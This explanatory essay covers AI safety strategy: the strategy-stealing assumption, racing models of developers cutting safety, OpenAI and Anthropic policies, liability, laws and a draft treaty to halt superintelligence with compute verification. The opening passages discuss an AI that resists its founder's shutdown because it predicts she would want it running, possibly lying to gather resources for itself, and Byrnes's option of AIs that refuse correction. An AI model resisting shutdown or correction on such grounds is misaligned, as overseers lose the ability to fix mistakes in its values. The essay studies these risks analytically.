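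An AI that follows what its user would prefer on reflection might also resist correction. If Alder's founder tries to switch off her AI, it might predict that on reflection she would prefer it to keep running. If it resisted her on that basis, it would no longer be corrigible in the usual sense. Christiano allowed that it may be safer to make an AI always accept correction, even when its user would prefer otherwise on reflection.

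Christiano's answer shows that an AI can defer to people without being short-sighted, but Alder's founder can't easily check a prediction about what she would think after long reflection. If the prediction is wrong, her AI may spend ten years gathering the wrong things, and if the AI is lying, it may be gathering them for itself. Copying would then fail because the AI was not properly aligned, which is the failure Christiano ranks highest. If she avoids this risk by insisting on understanding every step, Dai's objection applies in full.

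### When a single attack can decide everything

The symmetry argument is about average shares, and a high average share is compatible with a lot of violence. Suppose that whoever attacks first takes everything, and that each of the hundred groups is equally likely to be first. Humans then still expect 99 percent of the future, because a human group wins 99 times out of a hundred. But this average holds only if every human group is as willing to attack as the unaligned AI is, including against other people. If all 99 are too decent to attack first, the unaligned AI takes everything.

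Copying an enemy's strategy is harder when the enemy is secret. One reader of Christiano's essay argued that with current technology, a group with only 0.25 percent of the world's resources would have a good chance of wiping out everybody else. The others wouldn't know they had an enemy, so they couldn't copy its strategy by launching a surprise attack of their own.

The researcher Steven Byrnes is also pessimistic about defence in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do most of what people can. Byrnes argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs would fail to protect people in many scenarios, partly because attack may be easier than defence and because people may not trust good AIs enough to let them act. If Alder's AI asked a government to cut the power to a foreign data centre tonight, officials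 would probably want weeks to check its evidence. Good AIs may also lack the resources for defence, and somebody has to stop bad ones from being built.

Byrnes thinks that better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems. The remedies that might work are extreme. One is to prevent everyone from building AGI, by force if necessary, and another is to build a massive defence system. The remaining option is to rely on friendly AIs that don't accept correction. This would avoid the delays of asking people's permission, but people would lose the ability to correct a mistake in the AIs' values.

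*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that attackers have often won because they need to find only one weak point. If a society has 1,000 weak points and each has a 99.9 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 37 percent. The essay also argues that the balance between attack and defence may differ from one kind of threat to another. If AI made defence much stronger in the most important areas, the world would have less need for measures that are hard to agree on, such as a pause in AI development.

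Byrnes's argument is strongest when an unaligned AI can prepare without being noticed, which is harder if the majority controls the AI's chips and electricity and is paying attention. Byrnes and Christiano disagree more about whether people would let aligned AI use good strategies in time than about whether it could find them.

### Values that lose because of what they are

The fear that competition destroys what people care about is older than the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered a future in which beings that spend time on art, humour and friendship lose to beings that put everything into growth. The winners might not even be conscious. He concluded that only a singleton could reliably prevent this.

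Shulman gave an optimistic answer in 2012. He argued that a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can begin by expanding just as fast as one that wants only to expand. Once it has claimed its territory, it can use the resources for happiness, and it gives up little by waiting. This is essentially the strategy-stealing assumption, which got that name in 2019.

Carlsmith's July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" examines how far this answer holds. He accepts that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with machines, but argues that human values might still compete. He compares this to parents hiring a guard for their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Human values can likewise direct AIs that do all the work. The question is then whether some values put their holders at a disadvantage even when AI serves those values perfectly.

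Carlsmith separates this question from the more familiar problem of competition that leaves everyone worse off. Rival civilisations might burn most of the universe's resources in a race to colonise it, although all of them would prefer to go slower. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals. Coordination can prevent this kind of waste because every party wants to avoid it. Coordination may be difficult to arrange, but Carlsmith hopes better technology will make it easier.

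Coordinating to avoid waste doesn't help against a rival that wants to burn through resources. Carlsmith's main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to agree to a slower race, because it needs matter to make them from. Locusts have no such reason, and might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. An agent that wants to use the galaxy for something can't copy them without destroying the resources it wanted, so Shulman's answer fails here.

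Less exotic values can also put those who hold them at a disadvantage. A developer who won't lie or steal may lose to one who will. If the most competitive way to run an economy involves a lot of suffering or tyranny, people who object to those things must either accept them or fall behind. Carlsmith doesn't find it very reassuring that liberal democracies have done well for about a century, since that is a small sample of the possible political systems. An agent that never stops to reflect may also gain an advantage over one that does, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards. These disadvantages resemble an alignment tax, but better alignment research wouldn't reduce them, because they come from the AI's goal and would remain even if the AI pursued it perfectly.

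Carlsmith admits that the locust example is a little unfair, since he was free to pick the most troublesome values he could think of. The assumption only has to hold against rivals that somebody builds or that competition produces, not every imaginable one. But he also sees a pressure that gradually pushes actors toward locust-like values. A company might start by pursuing growth for its shareholders and end up pursuing growth for its own sake. If that makes the company more competitive, others will become like it.

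He also doubts that a world of locusts would be entirely worthless. They would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and fight each other, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they might be conscious. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and thinks kindness to the weak is unlikely to survive if it brings no advantage.

The usual remedy is to restrict competition, for example by banning the creation of locust-like agents or limiting who may expand into space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need many such restrictions, though this frightens him. Whoever enforced them would need great foresight and enough power to stop new rivals while they were still weak. The enforcer could become a tyrant, or the restrictions could end learning and experiment.

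### Distance as a defence

If defence is easy enough, people may be able to leave locusts alone. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80 percent. The reader reasoned that targets are far away and take a lot of resources to reach, so whoever arrives first can hold a place by using a small part of their resources on defence. The reader therefore estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. This assumes that nearly all the value is lost if attackers have the advantage and almost none if they don't.

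Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines a war between two equally capable civilisations, each with a whole galaxy's resources and all the technology that known physics allows. An attacker would need to spend far more mass and energy than the defender.

80,000 Hours' *War in space* explains that lasers are a poor weapon between galaxies because a civilisation can spread out and move at random. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Over those 5 million years, a target moving at only 10 kilometres per second could travel more than 160 light years from where the attacker saw it. A wider beam would cover more space but would be too weak to do serious damage.

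An attacker can build huge machines at home to launch invasion ships, but the ships must carry their own fuel for braking, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). By the relativistic rocket equation, a ship whose exhaust leaves its engines at a tenth of the speed of light needs 242 tonnes of fuel for each tonne that arrives if it brakes from half the speed of light, and about 59,000 tonnes if it brakes from 80 percent of the speed of light.

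The advantage may not extend to everything worth defending. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge attacks, so a civilisation that wanted to be safe would have to do without them. The reader who gave the 80 percent estimate also put the chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay at about 40 percent. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Armour could not stop it, so people would have to prevent anyone from starting it.

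Strong defence also makes speed more important. If whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, even a small difference in speed matters a great deal. After a billion light years, locusts that travel 1 percent faster would be 10 million light years ahead, about four times the distance to Andromeda, and would reach many galaxies before anyone else. Distance would protect the galaxies people already held, but it wouldn't help them win new ones, and people who stopped to think before setting out would lose more of those new galaxies.

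Millidge's two civilisations also start a galaxy apart, whereas aligned and unaligned AI would start on the same planet, where an attack can arrive in minutes. Distance would protect aligned AI only after it left Earth, which it may never do. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that aligned AIs are likely to be controlled by companies, police forces and governments, whose leaders may not want to colonise space or may lack the authority to do it. An unaligned AI would have no such limits. If only the unaligned AI colonised space, people could keep 99 percent of the Earth but lose nearly everything beyond it.

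## Why competing developers underspend on safety, and how rules can change that

If most developers had aligned AI, they could tax rivals with unaligned AI or refuse to trade with them. But competition gives each developer a reason not to put in the work alignment requires. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which every team understands the danger but still takes less care than it would like.

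### The race model

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, a team gains little by being careless.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team.

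The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Alder and Birch are the only teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if Alder lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Birch has the same reason to cut its safety, and then Alder has a reason to cut again.

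The companies stop lowering their safety levels when both reach 0.5, because neither can then do better by changing its own level. If Alder went down to 0.4, for example, it could expect only 0.238 instead of 0.25. The chance of disaster is now 50 percent, and each company can expect half of what it would have had if both had stayed careful.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

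s = µ / (e × n),

or at total safety if this number is above 1. With two teams and µ at 1, halving the enmity is enough to remove the risk entirely.

### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or if everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
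|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams and a greater role for skill always make the race safer, while more teams usually make it more dangerous. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is the safest condition in every row.

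When everyone knows all the capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose Alder's capability is 0.7, Birch's is 0.5, and Alder's safety level is s. To overtake Alder, Birch would need a safety level at least 0.2 lower. Birch would then get about s − 0.2, compared with s × (1 − e) if it let Alder win. When e is 1, Birch therefore tries to overtake whenever s is above 0.2. To stay ahead, Alder has to lower its safety to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e.

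When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. For example, with two teams and e at 1, each team's safety is half its capability. A weak, reckless team wins only if all the other teams are weak too, which becomes less likely as µ grows. This also explains the one case where more competitors help. If e is 0.5 and µ is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

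Two of the model's assumptions make the race especially harsh. The team with the higher score is certain to win, however small its lead, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) changes both. In its model, a small lead in performance makes a team only somewhat more likely to win. Cutting corners then helps a team less, so the race is usually safer.

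Luck also changes the effect of information. Teams that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically. Emery and his colleagues find that the first effect is larger, making public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge, unless a small lead nearly guarantees winning. The older model's results suggest the opposite for bitter rivals. But if the losers' AIs can cause disasters too, the race becomes more dangerous, because losers tend to be the teams that took less care and each team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

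Today's AI market isn't very decisive, since OpenAI and Anthropic can both make a lot of money from AI systems that are nearly equal in capability. A race to superintelligence might be much closer to the original model if developers believe whoever gets there first will control what happens next.

### When safety research raises the risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that can use a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. They can also choose a weaker, safer version. Safety research makes each version less dangerous, but it may lead the states to use a version they would otherwise have avoided.

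In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful available version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster per attempt, the leader waits. If the two states draw level, they use only a weaker version. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both use the most powerful version immediately. Given their other numbers, research that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent would raise the chance of the whole race ending in disaster from about 4 percent to about 17 percent.

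More safety research always helps once the states are already using the most powerful version, because they can't respond by taking bigger risks. They reach this point sooner if they are bitter enemies. Safety research therefore leads to more risk-taking mainly when developers are still cautious enough to leave their riskiest systems unused. For example, if OpenAI lets a model use the internet because monitoring has improved, the model's added freedom offsets part of the gain in safety.

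In the same model, whether a close race between Alder and the laggard, Birch, is more dangerous depends on the enmity between them and on how capable Birch is. If enmity is moderate, or Birch is very weak, Birch waits, and a clear lead makes the race safer by giving Alder time to be careful. If enmity is high and Birch is fairly capable, Birch cuts corners to get back into contention, and the danger falls once it catches up.

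### Subsidies and the alignment tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when a government or a cloud company makes computing cheaper. Developers buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. More computing for performance, Xₚ, gives performance p = B × Xₚ^β. More computing for safety, Xₛ, improves the odds that a developer avoids a disaster:

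odds = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how well each scales. θ represents the alignment tax. If it is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. It can be negative if customers buy only systems that are both capable and safe, as they probably would with self-driving cars.

Suppose α and β are both one half, and Alder's odds of avoiding a disaster are 9 to 1. Alder then buys four times as much computing and divides it in the same proportions as before. Its odds improve to 18 to 1 if θ is 0, stay the same if θ is 1, and fall to 4.5 to 1 if θ is 2. In general, cheaper computing for everyone makes identical developers more dangerous when θ is greater than α/β.

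If the government gives one developer a large enough subsidy, the others can hardly compete, and the favoured developer can be as careful as it likes. This recreates the unipolar case. The subsidy improves safety only if the developer mainly wants to win, because one that also values having more powerful AI sooner may spend the money on that instead.

A small subsidy can increase the danger. If two developers are equally productive and θ is high, the subsidised one spends much of the money on performance. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety often increases the danger, because its rival skimps on safety to keep up. Subsidising the more worried developer works reliably only when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and when only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model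 for many values, and do not claim to have proved them.

These subsidies make computing cheaper for the developer but don't change θ, so a more capable system is still as hard to make safe as before. A subsidy paid only for safety work would be better targeted, although Alder could use it to replace money it would have spent on safety anyway. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheap computing in return for a promised level of safety.

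### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise if rivals are careless

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area of dangerous capability, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, if another developer builds or releases a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

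OpenAI's reason is that a rival's dangerous release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If a criminal can get the same help from Birch, Alder prevents little harm by refusing. The clause still drew criticism, and Fortune (2025) asked for comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on extreme risks.

The clause allows a downward spiral like the one in the race model, but a limited one. Suppose Alder's safety is 0.8 and Birch's is 0.7. Alder may go down to 0.71, but Birch can't respond if it has the same clause, because Alder is still more careful. Two companies with the clause therefore can't keep lowering each other's safety indefinitely. A third company at 0.2 could pull both of them down to just above 0.2, though the condition about overall risk might stop them earlier. Much then depends on OpenAI's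 own judgment of that risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the whole framework in August 2026.

Anthropic changed course more openly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised in its first policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that promise. The company now separates what it will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to those industry-wide measures unilaterally.

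Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if careful companies pause and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider there was too little effective regulation.

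Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons when it announced the policy. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had only weak evidence for persuading others. Second, although Anthropic had met its earlier, easier standard at a reasonable cost, one company may be unable to provide some of the protections that the old policy would have required. A RAND report says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

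### Does a promise to be careful help?

In the race model, Anthropic's main argument holds against a rival whose safety level Alder cannot change. Suppose Birch's safety is fixed at 0.2 and µ is 1. If Alder's safety is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 73 percent. If Alder switches to total safety, it almost always loses, and the chance of disaster rises to 78 percent.

But Birch may react. Suppose both companies start at a safety level of 0.5, with e at 1, and Alder promises total safety. If Birch fully believes the promise, it can get ahead without cutting many corners, so its best safety level rises to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to 12 percent. Alder benefits too. It wins only a third of the time, but its own AI never causes a disaster, so its expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

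With five teams, one team's promise to pause achieves much less, because the other four still race each other. The chance of disaster falls only from 80 percent to about 75. So the promise is most useful against one or two rivals who know about it, believe it, and would rather be careful if competition allowed it. Anthropic has some evidence that rivals react. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. But copying a document is easier than pausing, and by 2026 Anthropic no longer trusted that others would pause if it did.

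Some promises in the new policy still depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of safety, and will delay until it does. If a single competitor finds a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

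These promises don't cover the most dangerous case in the race model, in which a careless rival is close behind. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* partly addresses this by adding that Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause in other cases too. Rivals can't rely on that as much as on a firm promise, so it gives them less reason to be careful.

The companies have also behaved better than the model predicts for close rivals. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow releases. But OpenAI adopted those requirements after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack may have raised its estimate of the danger, or its fear of lawsuits and angry customers. Either change would make a team in the model more careful, but could fade.

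### Changing the race without a world agreement

Christiano's judgment that society could probably handle a 10 percent gap assumes that institutions help. If the gap is small, they need to change developers' incentives only slightly. Different measures change those incentives by acting on different parts of the race.

**Professional norms** can reduce both enmity and what a team gains by cutting corners. If Alder's engineers would resign over a reckless release, Alder gains less by winning that way. If they also see Birch's success as a good outcome, enmity (e) is lower. Anthropic's policy supports such norms by letting staff report breaches anonymously and by promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. Norms require few resources, but they work only on people who care what their profession thinks of them.

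**Shared safety methods** lower the alignment tax. In the race model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If better methods reduce this loss to t units, each team's safety becomes µ / (t × e × n) when nobody knows anyone's capability. With two teams and e and µ at 1, reducing the loss by 20 percent raises safety from 0.5 to 0.625, and halving it leads both teams to choose total safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's warning applies here too, since developers might use the new methods to justify releasing riskier systems.

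A leader may hesitate to give away methods that also help rivals build better products, but it could ask for something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides do better by keeping it. According to Jensen and colleagues, the leader has a reason to offer such a deal when the two are not too close in capability. The leading AI companies are often only weeks apart, so this condition may not hold for them.

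**Audits** let companies see how careful their rivals are. In the example with two companies, each company's expected payoff is twice as high if both choose total safety as if both drop to 0.5, but each would gain by cutting its own safety while the other stayed careful. With an auditor checking, Alder can promise to stay careful as long as Birch does. Publishing how capable each company's models are, by contrast, can make a close race more dangerous. An evaluator inside a company will usually learn about both its safety and its models' capabilities, so it matters what the evaluator may tell competitors.

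In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to work together to slow the progress of the most powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Altman also said OpenAI intended to place outside evaluators in its development teams. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on a safety framework for several weeks, but he gave no details.

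The plan may break competition law. Lawyers have warned that American courts could treat coordination between the big AI companies as an agreement to restrict output. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for work on safety, while Lehane thought none was necessary. An agreement to share a test that detects cheating by models seems easier to defend than an agreement to release fewer models, though releasing fewer models would do more to slow the race.

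Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company, argued that the leading companies could use calls for stricter safety to protect their lead, by setting rules that everyone else must follow. The rules may have that effect even if the companies are sincere. If they drive out small developers, the number of developers (n) falls, which usually lowers the risk in the race model but leaves power in fewer hands.

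**Liability** makes a disaster cost more for whoever causes it. Suppose the company responsible must pay a penalty worth d, measured against the value of winning. With two teams and e and µ at 1, the model then gives

s = 1/2 + d / (1 + d).

A penalty worth a quarter of the prize raises safety from 0.5 to 0.7, so the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 30 percent. A penalty as large as the prize is enough for total safety. But no company can pay more than it owns, and after a catastrophe there may be no court to sue in. Liability is therefore better suited to smaller harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. Preventing those may also prevent some larger harms that have the same causes.

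### Laws that set a minimum

A law can also set a minimum for s. If both companies must keep their safety at 0.8 or above, the chance of disaster is 20 percent, and each can expect 0.4 instead of 0.25. Companies may therefore welcome a rule that they wouldn't follow alone. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The company argues that common standards would keep careful developers from losing out, and says that its own pause in September hurt it competitively. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to change the incentives that affect the pace of development.

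The existing rules differ a great deal in force:

| Measure | Legal status | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Voluntary | Adequate safeguards before releasing a highly dangerous model, and during development for the most dangerous |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Voluntary | Regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases |
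| OpenAI's pledge on evaluators | Voluntary | Outside evaluators within development teams |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding | A published framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | A similar published framework |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, and protection against cyberattacks |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US Congress | Tests of new models by independent evaluators |
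| Proposal by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | In preparation in September 2026 | Safety tests before release, if the commerce secretary orders them |

The two state laws mainly require openness, so they act more like an audit than a floor. A company must publish a plan, but it largely decides how careful the plan should be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's plan under California's law and also summarises how it follows the EU's code of practice. The two American bills would go further by having someone outside the company test the models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI supports both bills, while President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that China could get ahead.

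The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a real minimum standard for safety. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California caps its fines at $1 million per violation, which is too little to matter much to a large developer.

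Whether a fine of 3 percent of turnover is enough depends on how much a developer saves by skimping on alignment. Suppose Birch has a turnover of $50 billion and costs of $30 billion, so the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. If Birch saves 1 percent of its costs, it gains $300 million a year, and the fine deters it if its chance of being caught each year is above 20 percent. If it saves 10 percent, it gains $3 billion a year and would come out ahead even if it paid the maximum fine every year. The Commission would then have to threaten to take Birch's model off the European market, which would cost Birch far more than the fine if much of its business is there.

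## What would be needed if aligned AI were far less efficient

Suppose Alder's aligned AI costs ten times as much as Birch's unaligned AI for the same work, or that nobody knows how to build aligned AI. Measures that could make up for a gap of a few percent would then achieve very little. Birch would save $27 billion of its $30 billion in yearly costs by using unaligned AI, enough to pay the maximum European fine of $1.5 billion 18 times. It could also offer very high salaries to engineers who don't share their colleagues' objections.

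A tenfold gap also makes small violations dangerous. In the compounding model, if the best AI earns 100 percent a year, unaligned AI that starts with 1 percent of the world's resources will control half of them in about 8 years. If inspectors had stopped 99 percent of the unaligned AI beforehand, the remaining 0.01 percent would still reach half in about 15 years, a delay of less than 8 years. With a 10 percent gap, the same inspections would cause a delay of about 90 years.

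In his Arbital essay, Christiano observes that everything about coordination gets harder as the efficiency gap between aligned and unaligned AI widens. Cheating becomes more tempting, there is less time to organise, the rules have to prevent a larger share of violations, and the consequences of failure are worse. But he points out that the size of the gap doesn't matter if nobody uses unaligned AI. Governments could try to bring this about by agreeing to limit AI development, by merging the leading projects into one, or by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far.

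### Shared fear as a reason to cooperate

Christiano's comparison with nuclear disarmament gives little hope that states could block AI many times more efficient than safe AI. Nine states still have nuclear weapons, and South Africa is the only country that has built its own and then given them up.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are more hopeful in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that leaders would find the political will to stop if they understood how likely superintelligence was to kill everyone. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which its owner controls, an AI that nobody can control threatens its builder as well as everyone else, so a state that gives it up is protecting itself.

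Whether this fear deters leaders depends on what they hope to gain. Suppose a state values its present position at 100 and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing everything if it builds superintelligence. If it values dominating the world at 200, building is worth 0.9 × 200, or 180, so the fear doesn't stop it. If it values dominance at only 105, building is worth 94.5, so it does better by holding back. The leaders of a rich and secure country may well be closer to the second case.

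But if the state expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway, it faces much of the danger whatever it does, so fear gives it little reason to hold back. Shared fear therefore works only if each side can see that the other has stopped. Fear is also a stronger motive for restraint when the danger is a sudden catastrophe than when it is a slow loss. If Birch's system merely diverts 5 percent of its output, few governments will be frightened enough to give up a tenfold saving. In that case Christiano's comparison may be too optimistic, because nuclear weapons don't bring their owners a steady income as such a system would.

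### An international limit on development

Scher and colleagues wrote the full text of a possible treaty. It limits the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI, measured in arithmetic operations:

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
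| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times as many as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. A cluster just below the limit, running at half its top speed, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

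The treaty also bans research into better ways of building general AI. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. The treaty treats anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. Penalties begin with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans, and member states may then disrupt the project themselves. Countries that don't join are not allowed to own AI chips that could help build superintelligence.

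A treaty like this could work however inefficient aligned AI was, or even if nobody could build it, because the treaty would stop aligned and unaligned superintelligence alike. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, until alignment researchers have solved problems reliably for years and agree that their methods work. They accept that the United States would give up its lead and that everyone would lose some of the benefits of better AI.

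The main objection is that the treaty has to succeed almost everywhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence in a country outside their treaty would be about as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

The treaty's value depends heavily on which countries stay out. By one estimate, if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A small country would struggle to get chips if the members controlled the supply, and the members could threaten it. Nobody could safely threaten China or the United States, so without both of them the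 treaty would be worth very little.

Delay could also make the draft inadequate. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but not necessarily later. Once developers have trained an AI that can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires much more intrusive inspections. Developers have released considerably stronger models since the draft appeared.

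### Could inspectors find a hidden project?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power consumption of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. This makes it possible to estimate what a secret data centre could do, assuming that its chips run at half their top speed:

| Hidden H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
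|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 6 hours | 23 days |

The largest of these would be hard to hide on an ordinary power grid, although a reactor like those on aircraft carriers could supply it separately. The smallest would use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes and contain about $31 million worth of chips. It could exceed the treaty's limit in less than a month. There are already about 500 data centres in the world with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and inspectors would have to look for sites much smaller than that. A given amount of computing also gets easier to hide over time, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year.

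Inspectors who watch power supplies are therefore likely to catch a project 100 times over the limit, but they could easily miss one that barely exceeds it. To find smaller projects, inspectors would have to account for the chips themselves and get information from people. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, which makes it feasible to interview many of them. If a secret project had 100 employees, each with a 1 percent chance per year of giving it away, there would be about a 63 percent chance of at least one doing so within a year.

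*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several layers of checks, since no single method is reliable. Inspectors could look for hidden rooms in data centres, install cameras to stop people moving chips, study suppliers' records and use infrared satellite images. If four methods each missed a hidden site 30 percent of the time and failed independently, all four would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But the failures might not be independent, because a state that split its training among many small clusters would make inspections, satellite images and power records less useful at once.

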